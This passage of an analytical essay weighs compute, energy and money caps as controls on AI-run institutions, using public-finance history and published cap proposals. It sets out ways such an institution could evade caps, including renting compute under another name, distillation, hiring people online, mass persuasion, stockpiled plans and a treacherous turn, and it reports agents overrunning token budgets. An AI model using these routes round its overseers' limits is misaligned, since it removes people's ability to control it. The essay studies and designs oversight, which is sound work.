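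Congress had given up the leverage seven months earlier, and no one broke a spending limit in this case. A milder form of the problem arises when an agency keeps its own fees. Federal courts, for example, can use fees they have collected to keep running for a while during a shutdown, according to Brookings' *What is a government shutdown*.

### Accounts outsiders cannot read

The National Reconnaissance Office runs America's spy satellites, and until 1992 the government did not admit that it existed. In 1994 leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that the office was building a headquarters near Washington for more than $300 million without properly telling them the cost. A joint Pentagon-CIA review found no intent to mislead but faulted how the office had presented the project in its budgets. Over the next two years officials discovered that the office had also accumulated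 unspent money, which they eventually put at about $4 billion. The director of central intelligence removed the office's two top officials in February 1996.

The senators had security clearances and a legal right to the information, but they missed billions of dollars because they relied on the office's own account of what its programmes needed. The office stayed within its appropriations, but it had asked for more than it could use and kept the difference. For several years, its budget did not limit its spending, and nobody outside knew.

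Ordinary citizens can learn much less. A 1949 law lets the CIA's director account for confidential spending by signing a certificate, and in 1974 the Supreme Court held that a taxpayer who wanted the agency's accounts published had no standing to sue. Since 2007 the government has published one annual total for the main intelligence programme, which was $76.5 billion in fiscal year 2024. Outsiders can check whether this total rose, but not how the money was spent.

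Accounts can also be impossible to check without being secret. In December 2025 auditors declined, for the eighth year in a row, to give an opinion on the Defense Department's financial statements, because the department could not supply enough reliable evidence. This means that outsiders find fewer of the department's mistakes, though it does not prove that the department overspent. In Candreva's data, external auditors discovered only one of the 102 Defense Department violations for which records show who found them, against five of 27 at other agencies. Candreva suggests a kinder explanation, that the department has large internal audit staffs and its employees feel safe reporting errors. Both explanations may be true, but an overseer who doubted the department's good faith could not rely on Candreva's.

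### Rules without sanctions

The Antideficiency Act's criminal penalties date from 1905 but have apparently never led to a prosecution, partly because agencies report violations so late. Candreva found that agencies took an average of 5.7 years to report a violation, with a median of four years and, in one case, a delay of 82 years. Prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes. By the time the reports came out, a third of the 357 people whom agencies held responsible had left. The agencies dismissed seven and suspended eight.

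These mild penalties fall mostly on junior staff. GAO records that the Consumer Product Safety Commission suspended an employee for three days for sending six work emails while on unpaid leave during a shutdown. No official seems to have been penalized for the billions paid to health insurers.

The larger obstacle is that the executive branch would have to prosecute itself. Super told Axios for *Trump shutdown workarounds test a 150-year-old law* (2025) that the Act's criminal penalties, long its strength, have become its weakness, because only the Justice Department can bring charges and it is pursuing the president's agenda. A later administration could prosecute within the five years, but the Biden administration brought no charges over the violations GAO found in the 2018–2019 shutdown. It is also doubtful that anyone else could enforce the Act in court. Private citizens would have to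 show that the Act gives them a right to sue, and the Supreme Court has generally held that Congress can defend its powers by means other than lawsuits.

*The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (Bagenstos, 2026) argues that this mattered less for most of American history. Agencies obeyed because they expected Congress to punish disobedience in the next year's budget, and courts mostly stayed out because that threat seemed sufficient. Bagenstos argues that this arrangement is now collapsing. The second Trump administration has pushed aside officials who enforced spending law inside the executive branch, and congressional appropriators have largely remained passive even after GAO found violations. Bagenstos is sceptical of the common proposal to turn to the courts instead, partly because many spending disputes never become cases a court can hear, and would rather Congress used its own powers. One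 way to do so, which Chafetz proposed in 2020, is for Congress to write each restriction so that the funding ends if the executive declares the restriction unconstitutional.

### Withholding money

Much of the present conflict is about impoundment, a president's refusal to spend, rather than overspending. Impoundment defeats the legislature's wishes without breaching any spending cap, since an agency that spends nothing stays under all of them.

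Since January 2025 the administration has impounded money on a large scale. The National Institutes of Health ended more than 1,800 research grants, and the agency that supports museums and libraries cut its spending to about 19% of what Congress had provided. GAO found both actions illegal. On 29 August 2025 the president asked Congress to cancel about $5 billion in foreign aid, so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to answer. In a lawsuit brought by aid groups, a district court ordered the government to spend the money. The Supreme Court suspended that order, saying the government had made a sufficient case that the Impoundment Control Act barred the lawsuit. POGO's *Reclaim Congress's Vital Power of the Purse* points out that the Act has no penalties.

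Impoundment matters for a resource cap mainly because of its side effects. In 2022 Congress required OMB to publish its apportionments, which had been hidden from the public. OMB took the database offline in March 2025 and restored it only after a court order. Apportionments limit spending as well as release money, so without the database outsiders could no longer check whether agencies stayed within those limits. Officials who learn that they can spend less than Congress requires without consequences also have less reason to obey its spending caps.

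### A cut-off that worked

Legislatures have also stopped an activity by refusing to pay for it. American forces left Vietnam in early 1973, but American aircraft kept bombing Cambodia. In June, Congress added a ban on funding the bombing to an appropriations bill. President Nixon vetoed the bill on 27 June, and the House failed to override him. But the fiscal year ended on 30 June, and the government needed new funding bills to keep operating. Members of Congress made clear they would put the ban in those bills too. Nixon accepted a compromise that forbade spending on combat in or over Indochina after 15 August, and the bombing ended on that day.

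The ban succeeded partly because the Watergate scandal had weakened Nixon, and Congress had paid for the war for years before it acted. But unlike the Boland Amendments, the ban covered an activity that observers in Cambodia could easily detect and that no foreign donor was likely to take over. It also set a date after which any air raid would be a violation.

An earlier bombing campaign in Cambodia had escaped control because it was secret. From March 1969 to May 1970, American bombers flew more than 3,600 sorties there while official records placed the targets in South Vietnam. Congress as a whole learned of this only in July 1973.

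### Conditions for a binding cap

Together, these cases suggest five conditions under which a cap would restrain an institution that wanted to exceed it. The cases come from public finance, and applying the conditions to computing is an inference, since nobody has yet capped an AI-run institution in this way.

| Condition | Where it was missing | Computing compared with money |
|---|---|---|
| One source of supply, which someone else controls | Prussia, 1862–1866 | Worse: many sellers and no treasury |
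| No independent income | Iran-Contra | Mixed: harder to deliver secretly, but money can buy it |
| A meter outside the institution | National Reconnaissance Office | Better: chips and electricity leave physical traces |
| Regular expiry | ICE since 2025 | Worse for owned chips, similar for rented ones |
| A sanction that outsiders can use | Antideficiency Act | Better, if an outsider can cut the supply |

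The supply of money is easier to control than the supply of computing because a state can require every payment to pass through its treasury. In Prussia, however, the government that parliament wanted to restrain ran the treasury itself. With computing, overseers would first have to create a single channel, for example by allowing the institution to use only chips that a separate body issues. Because few companies make advanced chips, overseers could watch new purchases more easily, but this would help less with chips that other people already own.

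The comparison is less clear for independent income. Saudi Arabia could support the Contras with a monthly bank transfer, whereas a gift of 20,000 chips would need a building and more than 25 megawatts of power. But a friendly government could let the institution use the government's data centre over a network, and an institution with spare cash could rent computing under another name. A compute cap therefore needs a money cap as well, but a money cap alone would not be enough because donated computing never appears in the accounts.

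The greatest advantage of capping computing rather than money is that computing is easier to measure. The satellite office's surplus was recorded only in ledgers that its own staff understood. At a large computing site, a utility can meter the electricity and inspectors can count the chips. Neither check shows what the computing is for, so a ban like the second Boland Amendment, which depended on what the spending supported, would be no easier to verify for chips than it was for dollars.

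Expiry is harder to arrange with compute. An annual appropriation ends with the fiscal year, but an institution that owns its chips can keep using them for years without another vote. Overseers could restore the annual decision by making the institution rent its computing, or by limiting something it has to keep buying, such as electricity.

The difference may matter most for sanctions. Personal penalties reach only the humans who sign for an AI-run institution, whereas cutting off the power stops computation whoever is in charge and doesn't require a prosecutor. But someone outside the institution must control the switch and be willing to use it. Congress could accept an end to the bombing of Cambodia, but it would find it much harder to shut down a body that was protecting the country from attack. An institution that knew this could use up its allowance early and expect to receive more.

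## Caps on chips, computing rate, total computation and energy

Overseers could cap an AI-run institution's computing by limiting the number of chips, their speed, the total operations they perform or the electricity they use. Each limit would still allow something that another would prevent. Most proposals that give numbers concern AI developers or single AI systems, so applying them to an institution is an extrapolation.

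### From slow hardware to numerical limits

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, discussed hardware limits in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "stunting". An AI's makers could limit its intelligence by running it on slow hardware or giving it little memory. Bostrom saw a dilemma, because a lightly stunted AI might still be clever enough to find a way to improve itself, while a heavily stunted one would be no more useful than ordinary software.

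Andrew Critch and David Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), divide the work of delegating to an AI into comprehension, instruction and control. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a system, even when people don't understand it or have failed to tell it what they want. A hardware limit fits under control because people can remove half of an AI's chips without understanding its reasoning.

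Proposals for numerical caps appeared in 2023. *Taking control* (2023) called for a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the size of ChatGPT. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) turned the idea into a draft treaty, using principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued for hard limits on the total computation used to train a system and on the speed at which it runs. He set these limits at 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s in *How to not build AGI*, part of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*.

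### A 10-megawatt site

A worked example makes these limits easier to compare. Suppose that an AI-run institution has one data centre with a 10-megawatt power supply and fills it with H100 chips. Each chip takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding machine, the network and the cooling. The site therefore has room for

10,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 7,100 chips.

An H100 has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Chips seldom keep up their rated speed, partly because they have to wait for data, so assume that they average 40% of it. There are about 31.5 million seconds in a year, and in that time the site performs

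7,100 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.5 million s ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| What an overseer could count | The 10-megawatt site |
|---|---|
| Chips installed | 7,100 |
| Rated speed | 7.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Average speed | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Operations in a year | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chip-hours in a year | 62 million |
| Electricity in a year | 87,600 megawatt-hours |

### Installed chips

The most detailed proposal to limit chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FLOP/s of capacity, whatever chips provide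 it.

Without such a unit, a cap of 7,100 chips would let the institution replace its H100s with Nvidia's newer B200s and run about ten times as much inference, according to the rough figures in Keep the Future Human.

The draft treaty also has to define a cluster, or an owner could split one up on paper. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job over a network. A cluster can exceed the limit through its memory as well as its speed. Broken chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction.

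Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 as a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, and a lower limit would be harder to enforce because small clusters are hard to find. They also wanted unmonitored chips to be too slow for forbidden training. By their estimate, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the treaty would allow in one training run. This assumes that the chips average 50% of their rated speed and use 8-bit numbers, which they process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Any conversion from chips to operations depends on such assumptions, and under those made for the 10-megawatt site, the same chips would take five years.

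The example site has about 440 times as many chips as the draft allows without monitoring. At Scher and colleagues' price, the chips would have cost about $220 million. The institution would have to declare the site but could keep all the chips, because the draft sets no ceiling for monitored facilities. However, the draft lets the treaty's governing council limit how many AI chips are made worldwide each year, to prevent any country from stockpiling them. The overseers of a single institution could similarly limit how many chips it buys.

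A chip cap limits how many copies of its models an institution can run at once. If one copy takes three dozen chips, in line with the estimate by Sastry and colleagues, the site can hold about 200 copies, though each can work on many tasks at the same time. The cap doesn't limit how long the copies run or what they work on, so the institution could stop its ordinary work for a month and use every chip to train a successor.

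Overseers could make that harder by limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text of a finished model's questions and answers. Training one model across several groups requires them to exchange far more data, because each group has to share the adjustments it has calculated for the model's parameters. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough, provided that inspectors had physical access.

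The example site would become 55 such groups, each able to run finished models but also to train a model by itself. At 40% of its rated speed, a group of 128 H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. Limiting connections therefore reduces the size of the successor that an institution can train in a given time, but does not prevent training.

### Operations per second

A cap on computing rate limits how much work an institution's models can do at any moment. Its effect is easiest to see in tokens. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, the 10-megawatt site could process about 14 million tokens a second. That would be enough for 280,000 agents at 50 tokens a second each, or for 28,000 agents that work ten times as fast. (Both figures are generous, since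 chips usually fall well below 40% of their rated speed when they write text.)

A cap on a site's computing rate limits the number of agents multiplied by their speed, so the institution can run more agents slowly or fewer agents quickly. Overseers worried about decisions coming faster than humans can respond would also need to limit each agent's speed. *Keep the Future Human* includes a speed limit on individual models among the controls that manufacturers could build into chips.

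Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to an AI system, which may consist of several connected models and other software. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* calculate the rate by dividing the computation used to produce the next output by the time since the previous one. For a single model that runs steadily, the result is about the speed of the cluster it runs on. Reaching the cap would take roughly 100,000 H100s. At its full rated speed, the example site would be at 7% of the cap, but at seven times the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s level at which Aguirre would require reports to a regulator.

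This cap is meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and it would not restrain an institution the size of the one in the example. Keep the Future Human concedes that limits on computation are unlikely to prevent AI that could seriously disrupt society unless the limits are quite low. An institution could also divide its work among many separate systems, each under the limit.

A lower cap on computing rate would slow an institution down without stopping it from reaching any particular conclusion. At half the rate, the same analysis takes twice as long. That delay could matter a great deal during a cyberattack but very little in ten-year planning.

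### Total operations

Limits on total computation can apply to one training run, one model or a period of time. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any run above 10²³ FLOP that further trains an existing model. Developers would need inspectors' approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP. The treaty would count the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that developers could not lower the count by using numbers with fewer bits. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what the trained model can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training.

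| Limit on training | Time for the 10-megawatt site to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP: approval needed (Scher and colleagues) | 1 hour |
| 10²³ FLOP: ban on further training of existing models (Scher and colleagues) | 10 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP: ban on all training runs (Scher and colleagues) | 4 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP: threshold in the EU's AI Act | 6 weeks |
| 10²⁷ FLOP: ban (Keep the Future Human) | 11 years |

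The compute limits in the two bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Aguirre set the limit above the compute used in any earlier training run, while Scher and colleagues set it slightly below what was used to train the leading models of August 2025. They counted between 50 and 100 models whose training had already taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Both proposals let officials change the limit later, partly to keep up with better algorithms.

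A limit on each training run makes it harder to train one large successor, but it doesn't limit total computation. The example site could complete 90 runs in a year, each just within the 10²⁴ limit. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons each but likewise didn't limit their number. The draft agreement also leaves inference largely free. Scher and colleagues explain that they want to prevent dangerous models from being trained because controlling how people run them would take more invasive measures. An AI-run institution with a permitted model could therefore use all its computing to deliberate and act.

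Aguirre's broader total covers the computation behind an AI's output, including training the model, preparing its data and producing the output. If a developer trains a small model on text written by a larger one, the larger model's training counts too. When one AI output feeds into another, the computation behind the first counts toward the second unless a human has significantly changed the input.

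This last rule could have a large effect on an institution that AI systems run, because its agents would read one another's reports and today's decisions would depend on yesterday's. Read literally, the rule would keep adding to the count until a human made a significant change. If the example site used a model whose training took 10²⁶ FLOP, its outputs would reach the 10²⁷ limit after about ten years of continuous work. The cap would then act as a lifetime budget, and human intervention would restart the count. Aguirre wrote the rule for AI models in general and does not discuss this case. The rule would also be difficult to apply, because somebody would have to trace which computations had influenced which outputs and judge which human changes were significant.

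An annual total would be simpler, and it is the cap most like an appropriation. Overseers might allow the site 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, half of what it can perform, and let the institution divide this between training and inference. That would limit the amount of deliberation but not its speed. To stop the institution from using up its allowance early, overseers could release the allowance in instalments, as OMB does with appropriations. Keep the Future Human describes a metering system in which a regulator licenses a certain amount of training or inference at a time, after which the user needs new permission.

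### Electricity

A limit on electrical power restricts how many chips a site can run at once, and a limit on energy restricts how long it can run them. If overseers allowed the example site 43,800 megawatt-hours a year, half its normal use, it could run all its chips for six months or half of them all year. Both limits apply to training and inference alike.

Limits on electricity avoid the question of what counts as an AI chip. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and their treaty would leave a more precise definition to an annex. A power limit covers everything plugged in, including ordinary servers and air conditioning.

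Electricity use is a loose measure of computation. If engineers improved the cooling so that each chip took 1.3 kilowatts instead of 1.4, the site would have room for about 550 more chips. If they raised the chips' average use from 40% to 50% of the rated speed, the site would perform a quarter more operations within the same 10 megawatts. Replacing the chips with more efficient ones could add much more. None of the proposals described so far would cap electricity, though Keep the Future Human would have developers report the energy used for each output.

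### The share for one use

Dean and Larsen consider a 15% cap, starting in January 2027, on the share of computing that AI companies may use to make their models more capable. They roughly estimate that the cap would cause a one-year delay in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They do not expect the delay alone to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up more durable rules.

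The limited share includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and any inference that supports this work. It also includes serving customers' requests that the company then uses as training data, which account for 2 percentage points of the 66% in the illustration.

In the example site, a 15% share equals about 1,070 chips, or 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year. A single training run that used all of it would pass the EU's threshold. If the institution doubled its site, its research allowance would double too. A share cap therefore slows successor development relative to the institution's other work, but the institution can still increase both by growing.

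California legislators are considering a share cap. SB 27, introduced in December 2026, would apply from April 2027 to developers that have spent more than $1 billion in a year on advanced AI research and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The bill does not yet set the percentage. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but point out several ways around it. Developers might do their research with models below 10²⁵ FLOP, which the bill exempts, or let start-ups outside the cap do it. The bill would also let each developer choose how to count operations, so a developer with several types of chip could pick the method, and assign the chips, to make research appear to take a smaller share.

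SB 27 would also make developers wait before using a new model in their own research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge the compute cap and the waiting period about equally good. They would combine them because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period works better in the long term.

Other proposals change the form of the limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends minimum allocations, which the government would adjust as it measured how capable models were. IFP, an American think tank, would shift resources away from automated AI research only after that research crossed a risk threshold. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends an absolute cap on the computing that companies use for research, with a progressive tax below it and a separate cap on each training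 run. An absolute cap would suit a growing institution better than a percentage, because buying more chips would not increase its research allowance.

### Budgets for single agents

People already limit the resources that individual AI agents may use. Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs, for example, limited their agents' money in business tests. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team that deployed four research agents in late 2025 without a budget limit. Two of the agents got stuck asking each other for clarification, and nobody noticed for eleven days, by which time the bill was $47,000.

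Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a "contract" that software can enforce. It specifies the agent's inputs, required outputs, permitted tools, resources, time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions. The resources might be 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5. The software tracks how much of each resource the agent has used and ends the contract as soon as any one reaches its budget, even if the agent has plenty of the others left.

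Limits on single agents do not limit an institution that can start as many agents as it likes. Running the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, the example site could process about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ tokens a year, enough to give 4.5 billion agents 100,000 tokens each. Ye and Tan address this with a rule that the budgets an agent gives to the agents it hires may not add up to more than its own. One budget set by overseers at the top would then limit all the agents below it, much as an appropriation limits the instalments and allotments made from it.

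A budget can be enforced in two ways. The software can show an agent how much of its budget remains and rely on the agent to economise, but this often fails because models tend to overrun tight budgets even when given this information. The stronger method, which doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, uses a separate program to add up consumption after each action and stop the agent when the budget runs out.

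Even this program can stop an agent too late. An agent works by making a series of calls to a model, and in each call the model may write a short answer or reason at length. The program can count a call's tokens only after the call has finished. If an agent has used 39,000 of its 40,000 tokens, the program allows another call, and that call may use 17,000. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 before the program stopped it.

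If a single call can use at most *m* tokens, an agent with a budget of *b* can end up using just under *b* + *m*. To keep usage within the budget, the program would have to refuse any call unless *c* + *m* ≤ *b*, where *c* is the number of tokens already used. When several agents share a budget, it would also have to set aside *m* tokens for each call in progress. This rule usually leaves some of the budget unused, and it requires the model's provider to enforce the maximum length of a call.

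The experiments give only partial evidence that budgets restrain agents. In the largest, two agents wrote and tested code for 70 programming problems. With a contract, they used 90% fewer tokens on average and solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% without one. The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant. But the agents under contract used an average of only about 3,500 tokens out of a budget of 50,000, so the token budget can rarely have stopped them. Most of the saving probably came from allowing them three rounds of revision instead of six and telling them in their prompts to watch their use. In another experiment, Ye and Tan report no violations of the delegation rule in 50 trials, which means that the agents' budgets never added up to more than the total. That result is consistent with one agent overrunning its own budget by 40%.

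Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that stopping an agent after it exceeds a limit may also be too late because the agent may already have done something irreversible. Under Foster's proposal, software would predict consumption and intervene earlier, and agents would plan around their budgets, simplifying their work or negotiating for more when resources ran low. This is sensible for a company whose agent is halfway through a valuable job, but in an institution that overseers are trying to restrain, negotiating for more would bring back the habit that led Congress to pass the Antideficiency Act.

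## What a cap restrains and what it leaves free

A cap on an institution's computing protects people only if the institution can do little harm while it stays under the cap. The case for believing this rests on four premises:

1. An AI-run institution needs compute to act.
2. More compute lets it do more.
3. What it can do with the permitted amount is tolerable.
4. It cannot replace compute with something that has no cap.

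If all four are true, a cap keeps the institution's power tolerable.

### No compute, no action

Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents depend on compute, and they call this the "resource constraint thesis". They define an agent as something that behaves in ways that promote particular goals, and pursuing any goal takes resources. An AI that runs a vending machine needs stock to sell, and like any other AI it needs compute to run at all. Food gives a person only so much extra brainpower, but an AI agent with more compute can run more copies, reason for longer and keep more in memory.

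AI safety researchers usually treat this dependence as a danger, because it gives an AI with almost any goal a reason to gather resources. Arbel and colleagues also see it as a source of leverage. Anyone who can take away an agent's resources can influence what it does, even if the agent feels no fear, provided it can work out that it will fail without them.

This is why the proposal for A-corps, which are companies run by AIs, would have them own things they can lose. If an A-corp commits fraud, a court can order it to pay damages, which leaves its AIs with less money and compute for their own goals. The risk of loss should also make an AI manager careful about which other AIs it trusts with the company's funds. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money and compute and close.

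Like confiscation, a cap relies on the institution's dependence on money and compute, but it applies before anyone has done wrong. A cap can also weaken the threat of confiscation. An institution with a very small budget has little for a court to take, and one that can never grow earns no extra compute by behaving well. Arbel and colleagues count the prospect of lawful growth as a protection against a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. A fixed cap removes that incentive, although it also limits how strong the AI can become. Confiscation also works only if the institution cannot defy the court, which is a safer assumption about a vending-machine company than about an armed agency.

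More compute lets an institution do more, but the gain varies greatly. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that the returns to inference depend heavily on the task and the model, and that researchers know much less about them than about the returns to training.

On tasks where extra training compute improves results only slightly, such as political persuasion, a cap restrains the quantity of work much more than its quality. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults took part, with 19 language models instructed to change people's minds on political issues. Each tenfold increase in training compute shifted opinions by only about 1.6 percentage points more. A 90% cut in training compute would therefore barely weaken the arguments in each conversation, whereas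 the same cut in inference compute would eliminate nine conversations out of ten.

### Small budgets and large powers

Whether a cap is low enough depends on what else the institution controls. An agency with three dozen chips, enough to run one copy of a large model, could also have legal command of a national police force. It could write a few short orders a day for thousands of officers to carry out. Human rulers have commanded police forces without any computers, so a tighter cap would hardly reduce the agency's power. Arbel and colleagues also count rights and permissions as resources, because a licence to operate heavy machinery, for example, lets its holder do what others may not. By that definition, command of the police is the agency's most important resource, and only a change in the law can limit it.

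Now suppose that an institution needs to make just one good decision, such as when to launch a surprise attack. It thinks the question through in a hundred separate drafts of 10,000 tokens each. With a model of 100 billion parameters, this takes about

100 × 10,000 tokens × 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

A 10-megawatt site with 7,100 H100s performs that many operations in less than a tenth of a second. An annual cap could rule out the decision only if it were hundreds of millions of times lower than the site's annual capacity.

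An institution could also obey a strict cap on research while spying on a whole country. The 15% limit on research that Dean and Larsen considered for AI companies would leave the same site 85% of its computing for other purposes, enough for the model to read about 15,000 words a day from each of 50 million people.

In all these cases, the cap limits the scale of what the institution does, not its aims. Some harms need very little scale. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the computing needed for campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Puri broke historical campaigns into tasks, such as writing posts or generating images, and measured what each task took with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten V100s, Nvidia chips several generations old, would have been enough for any of the campaigns. They cost a few thousand dollars second-hand,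 and together they are rated only slightly faster than one H100. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry out the campaigns successfully.

Defenders of caps can reply that an institution with a bad aim can control a society only if it operates at scale. Puri accepts this for mass surveillance and drone swarms, which do more harm the larger they are. With 71 chips instead of 7,100, the institution in the surveillance example could read the words of about 500,000 people. It could still persecute an opposition party but not watch the whole country.

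Scale also affects how much human help the institution needs. An agency with little compute has to rely on human officers, who can refuse an order, delay it or tell a newspaper about it. If the agency has enough compute to replace them with AI systems, it no longer needs their consent. A cap could therefore preserve a check that has restrained human governments.

This reply is convincing for surveillance and the day-to-day governing of a population. It is much weaker for a surprise attack, or for a deadly pathogen, which Puri thinks an attacker might design with minimal compute. It also fails if the police are willing to obey, since the agency then already has thousands of people working for it.

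### Substitutes for compute

Human staff are the most obvious substitute. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that an AI manager called Luna recommended dismissing a shop employee, and that humans reviewed the dismissal and carried it out. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had forgotten the policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

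An institution with money can also hire strangers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent gains the physical abilities of the people it hires, who can drive cars, move objects and deal with others in person. RentAHuman.ai, a website where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 job postings from the site and found that 99 had come through channels meant for software. The median pay was $25 per worker. At that price, $1 million would pay for 40,000 small jobs, and writing the instructions would take almost no compute.

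The study does not show how much AI agents hire people on their own, because a human can also post through the software channels. Workers also could not tell whether a poster was an AI agent, because the site labelled nearly all its posters as human, including everyone who used those channels. Posters had filled few of the places they advertised, but some had already asked for help with fraud and impersonation. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 postings.

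A money cap would limit this kind of hiring, but it would not stop the institution from persuading people to work for free. American law already forbids federal agencies from accepting most volunteer work, and a similar rule for an AI-run institution would close part of this gap.

Persuasion takes less compute than the size of the leading models might suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters write at least 12 possible replies at each turn of a conversation, and another model chose the most persuasive. This raised the average shift in opinion from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, at least as much as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o achieved without this selection step. The comparison favors the small model, because a version of GPT-4o chose its replies, and writing 12 replies takes 12 times the compute of writing one. A method that needed less compute was to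 tell the models to use facts and evidence, which made them 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction did.

Even if each conversation took 50,000 tokens, including the rejected replies, the 10-megawatt site could hold about nine billion conversations a year with the 100-billion-parameter model, more than one for every person alive. It is less certain that so many conversations would give an institution power. The participants were reporting their opinions in a survey, which requires much less of them than obeying an AI or volunteering to work for it. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

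An institution under a compute cap can also draw on computation that someone has already done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how developers can get comparable capabilities with much less computing by reusing existing models or by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Further training of a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. An institution could also use its allowance to look for more efficient methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that even a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations it catalogues.

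An annual cap also leaves an institution free to reuse its past work. Osogami observes that an agent can store the results of its reasoning for later use, and that other agents can retrieve them. The institution could therefore build up a library of plans over many years and need little new computation to carry one out.

Partly for this reason, Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement, instead of how much it computes. Regulators would allow sequences of *T* actions if experience had shown that sequences of up to *T* − 1 carry very little risk. A long plan would then run into the limit however little compute the agent had used to produce it. But the proposal assumes that each single action is harmless because developers can identify and remove harmful ones in advance, which does not fit an agency whose ordinary actions include arrests or air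 strikes.

### What a computation budget makes checkable

Overseers might try to check in advance that the institution could do nothing unacceptable within its budget. A theorem by Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows how much a budget helps with this. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper who must decide which programs written by an AI assistant may run. In the simplest case, a program must never perform one forbidden action, such as opening a safe.

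Without a time limit, the gatekeeper can catch any program that breaks the rule by running it until it does. But no checking procedure can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. For example, a program might search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe only if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. Running it for a million steps without harm doesn't show whether it is safe. The general proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

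If the program has a budget of *T* steps, the gatekeeper needs to know only whether it opens the safe within those steps. This question is decidable because the gatekeeper can always get the right answer in finite time by running the program in isolation for *T* steps and watching.

The theorem shows that no method that is always right can be much faster on every program. Suppose that somebody offers a faster checker, *D*. An opponent can write a program that first runs *D* on the program's own code with budget *T*, and then does the opposite of what *D* predicts. If *D* answers "permitted", the program opens the safe, and if *D* answers "forbidden", it does nothing. Any answer that leaves the program time to act is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take so long that the budget runs out first. Its running time *t* on this program is roughly

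*t* ≥ *T*/*c*,

where *c* is a constant that depends on the checker. The program itself is short, and doubling *T* makes it only about one bit longer.

Real computers have finite memory, which makes questions about them decidable in principle even without a budget. A program that uses *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2*ᵐ* states, so if it is still running after that many steps, it must have repeated a state. But with only 300 bits, the number of states is about 10⁹⁰.

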